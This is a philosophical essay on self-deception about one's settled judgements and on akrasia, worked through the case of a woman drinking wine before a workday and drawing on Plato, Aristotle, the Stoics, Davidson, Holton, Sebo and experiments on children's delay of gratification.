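# Self-deception about one's settled judgements, and the authority of considered over momentary judgement

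## The problem: an hour's judgement against a settled one

Someone who has settled a question may judge it differently for an hour, under temptation, fear or fatigue, and may then mistakenly believe that their settled judgement has changed. This kind of self-deception falls between the older philosophical subjects of self-deception in general and akrasia, the Greek name for acting against one's own judgement of what is better. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates declares akrasia impossible. The subject also raises the question of whether a judgement reached in good conditions should have authority over the judgement of the moment, and if so why.

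After two years of bad mornings, Nadia has settled on the view that she should not drink on evenings before work. At nine on Thursday evening, a bottle is open on the table and having a glass seems fine to her. She thinks, "I have changed my mind about this," and drinks a glass.

A visitor in the kitchen would see Nadia drink the wine and, if she thinks aloud, hear her remark. At least four accounts of her state of mind fit that evidence.

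She may still judge, while she drinks, that she should not. In that case, the remark is an excuse she thinks of but doesn't believe. The philosopher Michael Bratman invented a case like this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) retells. Sam is depressed, deep into a bottle of wine, and has to be up early with a clear head. A friend supposes that Sam must think it best to drink, but Sam replies, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking."

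Or her judgement may have shifted for the evening while the settled one remains. At nine she does think a glass is fine, which Sam never does, but she knows this won't last. When she says "I have changed my mind", she means "tonight I see it differently", and if the visitor pressed her she would admit that by the weekend she will think as she did before.

The remark may also be true. Perhaps Nadia has knowingly changed her mind, because she worked out that the bad mornings followed late nights and had little to do with wine. If so, she will plan her weeks accordingly from now on.

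Finally, Nadia's judgement may have shifted only for the evening, leaving her settled judgement in place, while she believes she has given it up for good. What she tells the visitor about her own mind is then sincere but mistaken. This is the case that needs explaining, and it is harder to describe than it looks because ordinary speech and much philosophy use the same few words for all four cases.

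### What separates the four descriptions

A settled judgement is a verdict that a person holds over time and relies on without reopening the question. Nadia relies on hers when a colleague suggests a drink on a Tuesday and she declines without weighing the matter again. A momentary judgement is the verdict that a person reaches, or feels drawn to, at a particular time, whatever her settled judgement is. The two usually agree, so people rarely need to distinguish them.

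Akrasia is intentional action against what the agent judges, at that time, to be the better course. Donald Davidson's 1970 definition has three conditions: the agent does one thing intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to him, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. Sam meets all three, though how anyone can do so has long been disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "better judgement" in this literature means only a judgement about which option is better, not a wiser judgement. Because the agent must hold that judgement at the time of the act, Nadia is not akratic in drinking the glass if she thinks at nine that it is fine, however firmly she thought the opposite at breakfast.

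Many writers use "weakness of will" as another name for akrasia. Richard Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, distinguishes them. He imagines a man who finds all the arguments against eating meat convincing and eats it anyway. If the man has repeatedly vowed to give it up, he is weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits that he never intended to, he is akratic, and odd, but not weak-willed. For Holton, a resolution is an intention that someone forms partly to withstand contrary inclinations she expects, and weakness of will is the unreasonable revision of a resolution in the face of the inclinations she wanted it to defeat. The second case shows that someone can settle what she should do without resolving to do it. Nadia has very likely done both, but her mistake on Thursday is about what she judges she should do, whether or not her intention has changed.

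A judgement shift is a temporary change in an agent's verdict, caused by temptation or some other passing state rather than by new reasons. Holton describes how desire can corrupt a person's judgement, so that she does what she judges best but not what she would have judged best "in a cooler moment". Rioux (2022) gives an everyday example in *A Higher-Order Approach to Diachronic Continence*. She judges that two espressos in the morning are better than four, for reasons of health and money, and resolves to stop at two. After the second cup she revises the judgement, and later she regrets it. In The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, Nora Heinzelmann contrasts this kind of reversal over time with akrasia. Her example is a diner who resolves in the afternoon to skip dessert to get a good night's sleep, but at the table comes to prefer the dessert and orders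 it. The diner would be akratic if she waved to the waiter for dessert while telling her friends that she really preferred the sleep.

A change of mind is the replacement of one settled judgement by another. Writers on temptation often conflate this with a judgement shift. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conflict with an earlier better judgement is not akrasia but "merely a change of mind". Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, describes a smoker whose judgement shifts under temptation, and adds that "she changes her mind about whether to smoke". This usage is harmless when the only aim is a contrast with akrasia, but it hides the problem in Nadia's case. If every change of verdict is a change of mind, then someone who switches for an hour and switches back has changed her mind twice, and Nadia could not be wrong in what she thinks at nine, because it would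 be true by definition.

How long a new verdict lasts is a poor test of whether someone has changed her mind. Suppose a letter from Nadia's doctor on Thursday blames the bad mornings on a medicine, and a second letter on Friday withdraws the first. Nadia might change her mind and change it back within a day, each time for a reason. These count as changes of mind because the new verdict replaces the old one in guiding what she does. On Thursday, say, she accepts an invitation for the following Tuesday and stops treating the matter as settled the other way. Whether a verdict has come to guide her in this way depends on much more than the hour in which she reaches it, since a glass can vividly seem fine to someone who still runs her weeks exactly as before.

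There may not always be a fact about whether someone still holds a settled judgement. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2010) discusses people who sincerely judge that all races are intellectually equal but behave as if their own were superior. He regards these as "in-between" cases, in which it is not quite right either to ascribe the belief or to deny it. If Nadia drank every other Thursday and repented the next day, she might be an in-between case too, and there would be no clear answer to whether she still held her settled judgement. But if she has one glass in a long run of evenings without any, her disposition is intact and something has interfered with it for an hour, so she is not an in-between case. The error is possible as long as some cases are this clear.

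The remaining term, self-deception, means a false belief that someone acquires or keeps because of a motive or emotion, despite having evidence against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives roughly this as a minimal definition, but warns that philosophers dispute virtually every aspect of the notion, including its definition. In a typical example, a mother, Allison, falsely believes that her daughter has no learning difficulties, although most of her evidence suggests otherwise. Nadia's case has the same elements, though her false belief is about herself. It is false because her settled judgement remains. She has a motive for believing it, because the glass breaks no rule if she has changed her mind. She also has evidence against it, since she has had two years of mornings on which she thought otherwise, and she remembers that she still did at breakfast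 and that nothing has happened since except that a bottle was opened.

Without the motive, this would be an ordinary mistake. If Nadia were very tired, she might mistake a passing lack of conviction for a new view. She would then be wrong about her own mind without having deceived herself. The line between such a mistake and self-deception is not sharp, and theories of self-deception draw it in different places.

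Rationalizing a lapse is a milder failing than deceiving oneself about a settled judgement. The philosopher Alison McIntyre distinguishes people who break a resolution while still endorsing the judgement behind it from people who rationalize the lapse by dropping that judgement too. She thinks the clear-headed lapse is typically more rational, and even a modest accomplishment. If Nadia decides at nine that tonight's glass is fine, she may be rationalizing in this way. She deceives herself when she also takes that decision to mean that she has given up her general view about weekday evenings, which she still holds.

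### Settled is not the same as considered

A settled judgement can be a bad one, though the one in the example happens to look sensible. "Settled" describes the place a judgement has in a person's life. Whether the judgement is good depends on other things, including how she came to hold it.

The political philosopher John Rawls wanted moral theory to start from considered judgements, meaning those made under good conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* lists three such conditions. The person must be capable of reaching the right decision, which takes reasonably good information. Her circumstances must allow her to reach it, which they may not if she is scared or upset. And she must be motivated to get it right, which is in doubt if she stands to gain or lose by the answer. Rawls also set aside judgements made with hesitation or little confidence, in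 a passage that Edward quotes. Nadia at nine may pass that last test, since she may feel no hesitation. She does less well on motivation, because one of the two possible answers lets her have a glass of wine.

The idea applies to questions of any kind, not only moral ones. A considered judgement is one a person forms in conditions that help them judge well, such as calm, adequate information and time. Nadia's judgement about weekday drinking is considered as well as settled, because she reached it sober, in no hurry, and with two years of evidence.

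Other settled judgements have no such history. A landlord may have heard from his father that people from a certain district do not pay their rent, and have turned them away for thirty years without ever looking at the figures. His judgement is thoroughly settled, since he relies on it every month and it would not occur to him to reopen the question, but he has never considered it. A judgement can also be considered before it is settled, as when a woman spends a Sunday going through her accounts and concludes that she should sell her house, but means to sleep on it before she relies on the conclusion.

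A person can review a judgement repeatedly and still get it wrong. Nomy Arpaly gives the example of Emily, also reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctoral student in chemistry who has always thought it best to take the degree. She reconsiders periodically, and each time she discounts her growing restlessness and sadness and concludes that she ought to persevere, although her talents do not suit the work. Her reviews may be calm enough, but it is arguable whether they count as "considered", because they omit or discount the best evidence she has. If Emily quit on impulse one afternoon, she would be doing what she has most reason to do, against a judgement she has confirmed many times.

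A momentary judgement can also be correct, even when temptation helped produce it. Rioux asks her readers to imagine Liam, who resolves not to drink at a friend's wedding because he will run a marathon two days later. He knows that at the wedding he will come to think he should drink, and that afterwards his judgement will shift back and he will regret any drinking he has done. On one plausible way of filling in the story, Liam learns at the wedding how good it is to celebrate with these friends, and this outweighs a slightly better race. His judgement at the party is then a proper response to the considerations before him. (Rioux argues that he may still do better to abstain.) Cases like this blur the definition of a judgement shift, because the temptation that changes Liam's judgement also gives him a reason. Similarly, if Nadia's oldest friend is leaving the country in the morning, a glass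 together may be worth one bad Friday, and her judgement at nine may be correct even though she would never have reached it with the bottle closed. She could still be wrong to think that she had changed her mind about weekday evenings, because whether this glass is fine is a separate question from whether her settled judgement has changed.

### Three questions

Part of the explanation for the mistake must be that temptation can change a person's judgement within an evening. Holton, in a later book that Liberman quotes, holds it to be an empirical fact that temptation normally produces such shifts. But a shift alone is not a mistake, since the Nadia who says "tonight I see it differently" has undergone one and is under no illusion. We still need to explain how she gets from "a glass seems fine" to "I have changed my mind" when she remembers perfectly well what she thought that morning.

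This kind of self-deception is also hard to detect from any position. At nine on Thursday, Nadia would have to check her judgement with the same faculty that the open bottle has affected. On Friday she may see the evening quite differently, but she will be judging from a single moment then too, and in a particular mood. If she distrusts Thursday's judgement because it belongs to a single hour, she needs some reason to trust Friday's. The visitor is sober and has no stake in the wine, but has seen only one glass and heard only one sentence.

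Even if she could tell, we would still need to show whether and why the settled judgement should prevail. Its age is not a reason, or the landlord's opinion of his neighbours would have a better claim than Nadia's opinion of wine. A considered judgement has a stronger case, because calm and information help people judge well, though Liam at the wedding has some information that he lacked when he was calm. But Nadia at nine does not believe she still holds the judgement that is supposed to guide her, and it isn't obvious how she can be at fault for not following a view she sincerely thinks she has abandoned.

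## What happens to the better judgement in akrasia

Whether Nadia is wrong about her own mind depends partly on what happens to her earlier judgement while she drinks. Philosophers of akrasia face much the same question, because anyone who thinks that people act against their better judgement must explain what happens to that judgement when they act. A rival judgement might have replaced it. It might be clouded, as a drunk's knowledge is. The agent might alternate between it and its rival. Or she might hold it with full clarity and act against it anyway.

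Each answer limits which of the four descriptions of Nadia at nine o'clock can be true. Several theories of akrasia imply that Nadia cannot drink while judging that she should not, and some make it hard to describe her as wrongly believing that she has changed her mind.

### Near pleasures and the art of measurement

In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. Lamb, 1924), Socrates argues that passion, pleasure or fear cannot govern a man who knows better. He says most people think they can, and that they drag his knowledge about like a slave. He argues against this view from what the same people believe about pleasure.

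In Plato's Protagoras, Socrates asks why most people call some pleasures of food and drink bad. The only reason they can give is that these pleasures lead to disease, poverty and other pains, or deprive them of greater pleasures. Socrates concludes that they use "good" to mean pleasant and "bad" to mean painful, so he may substitute one word for the other. They usually explain a lapse by saying that a man does what is bad, knowing it to be bad, because pleasure overcomes him. If "the good" replaces "pleasure", he does what is bad, knowing it to be bad, because the good overcomes him. Socrates imagines a rude questioner laughing at this. The good cannot have been worth the bad, or the man would have done nothing wrong, and the two can differ only in amount. Being "overcome" must therefore mean accepting a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good, which nobody would do if he saw the amounts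 correctly.

Socrates suggests that people misjudge amounts of pleasure and pain for the same reason they misjudge sizes. The same object looks larger, and the same sound seems louder, when it is near. An art of measurement would correct these appearances and let the soul rest in the truth. People who lack this art follow appearances and keep changing their minds about what to do and choose.

For Socrates, the better judgement is absent when the agent acts. At nine the glass is near and Friday morning is far away, so Nadia overestimates the glass and judges that she should have it. She cannot be akratic, because Socrates denies that anyone who even believes another course is better will continue on his present one. She can undergo a judgement shift and mistake it for a change of mind, because she cannot tell from a wrong measurement how long it will last. Socrates would add that her judgement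 at breakfast was not knowledge, however well two years of mornings supported it, because knowledge would not have changed.

His argument depends on the premise that everything people want is an amount of one thing. If Nadia cares about doing her job well and regards that as a different sort of good from pleasure, then being overcome by pleasure is no longer the same as being overcome by the good, and the absurdity disappears. The comparison with eyesight also proves less than he wants. A distant hill looks small, but few adults believe it is small. Nadia may likewise find the glass enormously attractive without judging it better than a clear head, so she could drink because of how it looks without changing her judgement.

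### Knowledge in a drunk or sleeping man

In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that Socrates' view plainly contradicts the observed facts. He is willing to grant that some ignorance is involved, but he asks what kind. Before passion overcomes him, the akratic man ("incontinent" in most older translations) evidently does not think that he ought to act as he does, so any ignorance must begin with the passion.

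Some of Aristotle's contemporaries tried to defend Socrates' view by saying that only opinion gives way, since it is weaker than knowledge. Aristotle replies that some people are no less convinced of their opinions than others are of what they know. He also argues that if the conviction were weak and hesitant, we would sympathize with the man who abandoned it, but we blame him.

Aristotle answers that a person can have knowledge without using it, as a geometer does at dinner, and that acting against knowledge is strange only if one is using it at the time. Practical reasoning also needs two premises, one universal and one particular, such as "dry food is good for every man" and "this food is dry". Someone may have the universal premise in mind and not the particular one. Nadia might hold that she should not drink before work and fail to connect this with the glass in her hand. A man who is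 asleep, mad or drunk also has knowledge and yet, in a sense, does not have it, and anger and appetite put people into a similar condition by altering the body. Someone in this condition can still say the right words, and can even recite proofs or verses by the philosopher Empedocles, but he does so as an actor speaks his lines. Meanwhile he is actively thinking that this food is sweet and that sweet things are pleasant, and appetite moves him towards it. Aristotle concludes that Socrates was nearly right, because passion overcomes only the man's perception of the particular thing in front of him and not his knowledge proper.

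If akrasia is like drunkenness, the better judgement is clouded. Christine Tappolet observes in *Self-control and Akrasia* that Aristotle thereby appears to deny "clear-eyed" akrasia. On this view, when Sam says that it would be best to abstain, he may just be reciting the words. But Aristotle does not keep to the comparison with drunkenness throughout. He distinguishes impetuous people, who follow their emotions because they have not deliberated, from weak people, who deliberate but fail to stand by the result. He describes the weak as having the rational principle but not abiding by it. Sam, as Bratman describes him, sounds much more like the weak person.

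Aristotle's warning about words also applies to Nadia, though he does not use it this way. If someone in the grip of appetite can say "I know I shouldn't" when that knowledge is not active, she can also say "I have changed my mind" when nothing has changed except that appetite has taken hold of her.

Aristotle contrasts the incontinent man with the intemperate one. They pursue the same pleasures, but the intemperate man does so by choice, because he thinks he ought always to pursue the pleasure at hand. He doesn't regret this choice, so Aristotle considers him incurable. Aristotle compares his vice to consumption, because it is permanent, and incontinence to epilepsy, because it comes and goes. The incontinent man is overcome by passion enough to act on it, but he never comes to believe that he should pursue such pleasures without reserve. Aristotle likens him to a city that has good laws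 but doesn't use them, and the wicked man to a city that uses its bad laws.

Nadia's settled judgement is like one of those good laws. It is still in force on Thursday evening, but she does not apply it. If she had come to approve of drinking whenever she felt like it, she would resemble the intemperate man instead. But Aristotle also says that vice is unconscious of itself and that incontinence is not, and the mistaken Nadia does not fit this scheme. Her condition is temporary, like the incontinent person's, but until it passes she has the intemperate person's opinion of herself, because she thinks she has given up a judgement that she still holds.

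### One reason that turns too quickly

The Stoics denied that temptation involves any conflict between reason and something else. According to Plutarch, who wrote against them in *On Moral Virtue*, they held that a person has a single governing faculty, which reasons at one moment and desires or fears at the next. They considered a passion to be a bad judgement that the whole faculty makes, as violent and unstable as a child's outburst. On this view, people believe they feel two forces struggling inside them because the faculty turns too quickly for them to notice.

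On the Stoic account, then, the better judgement alternates with its rival. Before Nadia fills the glass, she may switch several times between judging that she should not drink and judging that she may, while having the impression of thinking both at once. She is never akratic, because her whole reason assents to drinking at the moment she drinks. This is the earliest account of a judgement shift that escapes the agent's notice, but the mistake it describes is nearly the reverse of Nadia's. She notices that her verdict has changed and overestimates how much else has changed with it, whereas the Stoic's agent misses the change and so believes that he is in conflict.

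Plutarch objects that nobody has ever perceived in himself the change of judgement the Stoics describe. A lover who reasons against his love goes on loving while he reasons, and when he gives in he still sees that he is wrong. Plutarch compares the Stoics to people who insist that the hunter and the beast are one body that keeps changing shape. This objection is weak, since the Stoics have already said that the change is too quick to perceive. But that reply also means that nobody can confirm the change by introspection, so the theory needs some other support.

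Plutarch does better when he compares temptation with ordinary changes of opinion. Aristotle, Democritus and the Stoic Chrysippus all gave up doctrines without distress, and even with pleasure, because the new opinion cancelled the old one and left nothing to resist it. In temptation, whichever side loses continues to cause pain, so Plutarch infers that there must be two things in the soul. A Stoic might answer that pain can linger through a series of quick turns, as ears go on ringing after a noise, and some people do find it painful to give up a cherished opinion. Still, the comparison identifies a real difference between being persuaded and being tempted, which would interest Nadia if she stopped to look for it.

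If Nadia's whole governing faculty now judges in favour of drinking the wine, it is also hard to say what part of her still holds the settled judgement, and so what she is mistaken about. The Stoic would have to allow that a judgement can persist as a disposition while the faculty is making the opposite one. Plutarch does not raise this difficulty, and his own view avoids it, because he thinks that the incontinent person keeps his judgement intact and that a stronger passion makes him act against it.

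### Davidson's two kinds of judgement

In the twentieth century R. M. Hare revived the Socratic position with an argument about evaluative language, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For Hare, to judge that I ought to do something is to answer the question "What shall I do?" with a command to myself. I cannot sincerely accept that command and then fail to carry it out when the time has come and I am able to, so my actions infallibly reveal what I judge. Someone who seems akratic may be unable to act otherwise, as Hare thinks Medea was, or she may be using "ought" in inverted commas, to mean that other people would say she ought. Nadia's "I shouldn't" would then report the opinion of her doctor or her mother, and the visitor in the kitchen could infer her real judgement from the glass.

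J. L. Austin's ice cream example is a good answer to the claim that people who act against their better judgement have lost control of themselves. At a college dinner, he is tempted to take two segments of a bombe that has one for each diner, and he takes them without snatching them or wolfing them down. Austin remarks, "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse." It is also hard to believe that everyone who stays on the sofa while thinking it is time to get up is merely paying lip service to a standard they do not accept, though some people certainly do this.

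Davidson wanted to keep some tie between judging and acting without having to deny that people are akratic. He found three claims plausible:

1. An agent who wants to do *a* more than *b*, and thinks he is free to do either, will do *a* intentionally if he does either of them intentionally.
2. An agent who judges it better to do *a* than *b* wants to do *a* more than *b*.
3. There are incontinent actions.

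Suppose Nadia judges it better to leave the wine alone than to drink it. The second claim implies that she wants to leave it alone more than to drink it. The first implies that if she intentionally does either, she leaves it alone. So she cannot intentionally drink the wine while she judges it better not to, and the same reasoning applies to anyone. The third claim then looks false, though Davidson was "absolutely certain" that it is true.

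His solution is that the word "judges" covers two different things. Practical reasoning begins with judgements of the form "in the light of *r*, *a* is prima facie better than *b*", where *r* is some consideration, such as how Nadia will feel on Friday. Such a judgement relates an action to a reason without yet favouring the action outright. Nadia can replace *r* with *e*, the set of all the considerations she thinks relevant. The result is as comprehensive as a judgement of this form can be, but it is still a different judgement from "*a* is better than *b*". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the gap with Hercule Poirot, who may observe that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard is guilty.

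The second claim concerns the unconditional judgement. Akrasia, as Davidson defines it, is action against the relational judgement that an alternative would be better *all things considered*. An akratic agent accepts that everything he has considered favours *a*, never goes on to judge that *a* is better, and does *b*. All three claims can therefore be true, and the agent does not contradict himself. He is still irrational, because he violates what Davidson calls the principle of continence, that we should do what we judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. An akratic drinker has a reason for drinking, but he cannot give a reason for drinking when he believes that, all things considered, it would be better not to, and so his own behaviour strikes him as "essentially surd".

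Davidson's akratic agent thus holds the better judgement as a conditional verdict, based on all her reasons, but does not hold it unconditionally. This suggests a way for Nadia to go wrong about herself that Davidson does not consider. At nine she may judge that her reasons, taken together, count against the glass, and also judge, without qualification, that she had better have it. If she asks herself what she thinks, the unconditional judgement comes to mind, and because it is new, she may conclude that she has changed her mind. But her assessment of her reasons as a whole has not changed, and one would expect it to if she had changed her mind for a reason.

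Most philosophers who have written on this since think that Davidson's solution does not account for Sam. Sam says that it would be best to abstain, with no "in the light of" attached, and nothing suggests that he is waiting to draw a conclusion, as Poirot is. Davidson has to say that Sam cannot really have made this judgement, which puts Davidson uncomfortably close to Hare's view.

One way out is to give up the second claim. Alfred Mele holds that the strength of a want may not match the agent's own evaluation of what she wants, and that a reward's nearness can give it more influence than her reflective evaluation of it would justify. Socrates also noticed the influence of near pleasures, but he attributed it to an error of judgement. On Mele's view, Nadia can reach for the glass because it is close, without being fooled about its worth and with her better judgement fully present. This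 view allows judgements to shift on other occasions, so it leaves all four descriptions of Nadia open.

Tappolet defends the possibility of such clear-eyed cases. Her Ulysses is not tied to the mast, and he jumps overboard to join the Sirens while judging that he has decisive reasons to stay on the ship. One could instead say that the songs changed his evaluation, or that he believes he should stay only in a dispositional sense and is not actually judging so as he jumps. Tappolet accepts that both of these cases are possible, but the clear-eyed one seems possible too, and she thinks that anyone who denies it must give a reason. A traditional reason is that people act intentionally only in pursuit of what they see as good, so Ulysses must judge it best to jump. She replies that a desire or an emotion can present something as good without any judgement. That seems right, and so a glass can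 *seem* fine to Nadia while she still judges that it is not. But the possibility of clear-eyed akrasia does not show that hers is a case of it, because the only evidence is a glass and a remark, which fit the rival descriptions equally well.

### Could she have put the glass down?

If Nadia's better judgement was fully present and a stronger motive defeated it, we may wonder in what sense she drank freely. The usual answer is that a weak person could have resisted and a compulsive one could not. Gary Watson argued in 1977 that nobody had justified this answer. If Nadia could have resisted, we need to know why she did not. Watson thinks that if she chose not to act on her judgement, she must have changed it, and so she was not akratic. If she did not choose, she seems to have been unable to resist, like the compulsive drinker. Watson proposed instead that a weak person has failed to develop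 normal self-control, whereas a compulsive desire would defeat even normal self-control.

On Watson's argument, Nadia either no longer judges that she should abstain or cannot help herself. The first case does not show that she has changed her settled judgement, because the argument concerns only her verdict at the moment of choice. By the weekend she may again think, as she always did, that she should abstain.

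Wall (2009), in *Akrasia and self-control*, disputes the inference that someone who chooses not to carry out a judgement has changed it. He argues that the inference relies on a "principle of closure of evaluation", and that this principle can fail. A possible example is someone who judges it best to abstain from drinking but does not judge it best to make the tedious effort that abstaining would take this evening. She could decline to make the effort without revising her judgement about the drink. This state of mind is believable, though Watson could ask how she fails to notice that abstaining requires the effort.

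Tappolet gives another reason to think that akratic agents act freely. We hold people responsible for akratic actions, which would be unfair if an irresistible urge had made them act. At most we could blame them for never having developed more self-control, but that is a different fault. Our practice therefore treats akratic agents as free, which is some evidence that they are. But this evidence does not show that the practice is justified, which was Watson's question.

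### One judgement for a part, one for the whole

All of the accounts so far try to explain what happens to a single better judgement. Jeff Sebo, in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, suggests that the agent makes two best judgements at once, one more comprehensive than the other.

Sebo's example is someone who values career a little more than family while at work, and family a little more than career while at home, as if a work self and a family self had to share a life. The two selves compromise by forming a picture of "me as a person", who values both equally, and by mostly acting on that picture. Suppose that one morning the family self wants to leave for the office at ten, but the compromise is to leave at nine. The person may think that he has most reason to leave at nine, but that the part of him currently in control has most reason to leave at ten. If he leaves at ten, he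 acts on a best judgement but against a more comprehensive one, which Sebo considers akrasia.

Sebo thinks that most people are like this, though less tidily. What we want depends on the company, how tired or drunk we are, and much else. We simplify by imagining a stable self at what he calls the centre of psychological gravity, a kind of average of our traits across situations. We also have more local stories about how we are in particular settings. Akrasia feels paradoxical because we mix up the general story with the local ones. Someone who stays for a few extra drinks accuses himself of irrationality when he says "I decided to stay even though I wanted to call it a night". It would be more accurate to say that his drinking self wanted to stay.

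Sebo anticipates the objection that the judgement for the part is not a best judgement, but just one of Davidson's prima facie judgements, relative to a few considerations. He replies that it takes into account all the reasons that the person attributes to herself as she is now. It is partial only in relation to the longer-lived person, much as what is best for me may be partial in relation to what is best for my family. The comparison with a family is weaker in another respect, because family members can object when one of them goes her own way, whereas Nadia's weekend self is not present to object when she drinks. Sebo also regards the person as a whole as an abstraction that does not, strictly speaking, act. The settled judgement would then belong to a useful simplification, while the self who drinks is real. This makes it harder to justify giving the settled judgement authority over the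 evening's on Sebo's view than on Aristotle's.

However, this account is the most promising of these as a description of Nadia's mistake. She can be akratic if she makes both judgements, and she can recognise what is happening that evening if she says "part of me thinks a glass is fine". Sebo points out that people use "I" and "part of me" interchangeably, sometimes in the same breath. When Nadia says "I have changed my mind", she attributes her current self's new verdict to the whole person. Sebo describes a similar mistake about actions, in which people attribute what the current self did to the whole person and then feel irrational or compelled. He adds that people often find it hard, even from the inside, to distinguish their current self from a drive they cannot overcome, and that those who would rather not take responsibility may prefer to blame the drive. Nadia instead avoids blame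 by taking full responsibility for the glass and presenting it as her considered policy.

### Weakness of will without akrasia

Holton distinguishes weakness of will from akrasia by defining it in terms of broken resolutions rather than better judgement. His meat-eater, who never resolved to stop, is therefore akratic but not weak-willed. Dodd's *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) quotes Holton's claim that in the central cases people "fail to act on their intentions". Not every such failure is weakness of will. If I resolve on Monday to run on Tuesday, and break my leg on Tuesday morning, I am right to give up the plan. But if I made the resolution because I expected to feel lazy, and give it up because I feel lazy, I am weak-willed.

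By this standard, Nadia can be weak-willed whatever has happened to her judgement. Suppose she had resolved not to drink on weekday evenings and gives up the resolution because the wine looks good. She is weak-willed if she drinks while thinking that she should not, and also if the wine has tempted her into thinking that she may. She is not weak-willed if she drinks because she has discovered that late nights were to blame, since that gave her a good reason to revise the resolution. So we cannot infer which judgement she held at nine from the fact that she was weak-willed.

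Holton also claimed that his account captured what ordinary people mean by "weakness of will", and that acting against one's better judgement was a philosophers' invention. Mele disagreed. He distinguishes a person's evaluative commitments, roughly her judgements about what would be best, from her executive commitments, roughly her resolutions, and holds that ordinary people call someone weak-willed for violating either. He supported this with surveys, whereas Holton had relied on reflection and on questioning colleagues, friends and students. Holton and Joshua May admit this in *What in the world is weakness of will?* (2010), where they re-examine Mele's studies and add experiments of their own.

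Holton and May conclude that both of them had been wrong. People are most inclined to speak of weakness of will when a case combines several features, and less inclined as features are removed. Two of these features are acting against one's judgement and breaking a resolution, but neither is enough by itself. The moral character of the action also makes a difference. Holton and May therefore propose that the ordinary notion is a cluster concept, with central examples but no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. Beebe (2013), in *Weakness of will, reasonability, and compulsion*, interprets the accumulated surveys in the same way and reports four further experiments, which vary how reasonable the resolution was and whether the agent acts from compulsion or addiction.

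These surveys are good evidence against Holton's claim about ordinary usage and against the long habit of equating weakness of will with akrasia, but they are not evidence about what goes on in a tempted person's mind. To separate the two notions, Holton and May describe a smoker who thinks it best to stop but has no plan to, and they can stipulate what she thinks. Nobody can do that for Nadia at nine o'clock, and people may well call her weak-willed whether she still believes she should not drink or the open bottle has led her to think she may.

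## How temptation alters judgement

Liberman quotes Holton's claim, from *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), that temptation normally shifts people's judgement. The claim needs evidence about what people think while they are tempted. If Holton is right, Sam is unusual, and a drinker usually thinks drinking is the better course by the time she drinks.

Holton limits his claim about altered judgement to ordinary temptation. Ferrero (2012) explains, in a review also titled *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, that Holton thinks addiction leaves judgement unchanged. Instead, desire moves the person to act regardless of their judgement, much as some animals in drug experiments pursue a reward out of all proportion to how much they seem to like it.

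It would count against the claim about ordinary temptation if people who were giving in usually reported that the other course was still better, and we had grounds to trust their reports. It would also count against the claim if their desire for the treat grew while their opinion of the alternatives stayed the same, or if the new verdict came only after the lapse, as an excuse, since it could not then explain the lapse. The order of events is left open in Holton's earlier paper, where he remarks that people who give up the effort of resisting often convince themselves "at the same time" that they have no good reason to resist.

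The evidence also has to be about what the person judges, not just how things seem to her. Liberman describes a recovering alcoholic to whom a bottle of whiskey seems to offer a reason to drink, although he does not believe he has one. Most experiments on temptation could not easily distinguish him from someone whose judgement had changed.

### Children waiting for a treat

Holton's main evidence is Karniol and Miller's *Why Not Wait?* (1983), which reports three experiments with 158 third-graders, who would have been about eight or nine years old. The children could have a less preferred reward immediately or wait for one they preferred. In the first experiment, the preferred reward was in front of them, and after ten minutes they valued it less than they had at the start. In the second, this drop occurred only when the two rewards had started out very close in value. In the third, the researchers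 varied how similar and how conspicuous the rewards were and timed the waits. The children waited the least time in the conditions that had produced the largest drop in value.

Temptation lowered the value the children placed on the reward they were waiting for, rather than raising the value of the one at hand. If Nadia is like them, she could give in at nine o'clock without finding the wine especially wonderful, because a clear head on Friday no longer seems worth much. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* Holton concludes that dwelling on the benefits of holding out can make people more likely to give in, since under temptation they judge those benefits less valuable. He adds that this happens only when the two rewards are roughly comparable. When the reward for holding out is much larger, thinking about it seems to strengthen people's resolve.

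This condition limits how much the study can support a claim about what temptation "normally" does. If Nadia thinks a clear head is worth far more than a glass of wine, the results give no reason to think she will come to value a clear head less. But her choice may be closer than it looks, because one glass against one slightly slow morning is nearly a tie, even if a life with weekday drinking is much worse than a life without it. The same is true of many temptations, because people usually give in to them one cigarette or one glass at a time.

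The results also do not directly measure judgements about what to do. The children rated a reward, and a child could rate it lower without concluding that waiting was no longer worthwhile, natural as that conclusion would be. Ratings fell in the same conditions in which waits were short, but this does not establish that the children who gave up were the ones whose opinion of the reward had fallen.

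Holton explains the shift in judgement by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash. The tempted person foresees that she will probably give in. She dislikes thinking that she is about to do something foolish, and she can avoid thinking so by deciding that it isn't foolish. Ferrero points out that Karniol and Miller's studies support only the shift, and that the explanation is Holton's own. He asks why she would revise her evaluation rather than her prediction that she will give in. He suggests that a desire might change her evaluation simply by keeping her attention on what is attractive about the treat. Liberman asks why she would predict that she will give in at all, when she has resolved not to.

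These are serious gaps, but the dissonance explanation has one advantage in Nadia's case. Schwenkler (2024), in *How Temptation Works*, notes that the pressure that leads someone to judge a second glass worthwhile would also lead her to judge that she will go on thinking so. This makes sense, because a judgement she expected to drop by morning would do little to stop the drink from looking foolish. Nadia would then wrongly expect her new judgement to last, which would partly explain how she gets from "a glass seems fine" to "I have changed my mind". However, this conjecture rests on another, and Karniol and Miller tested neither.

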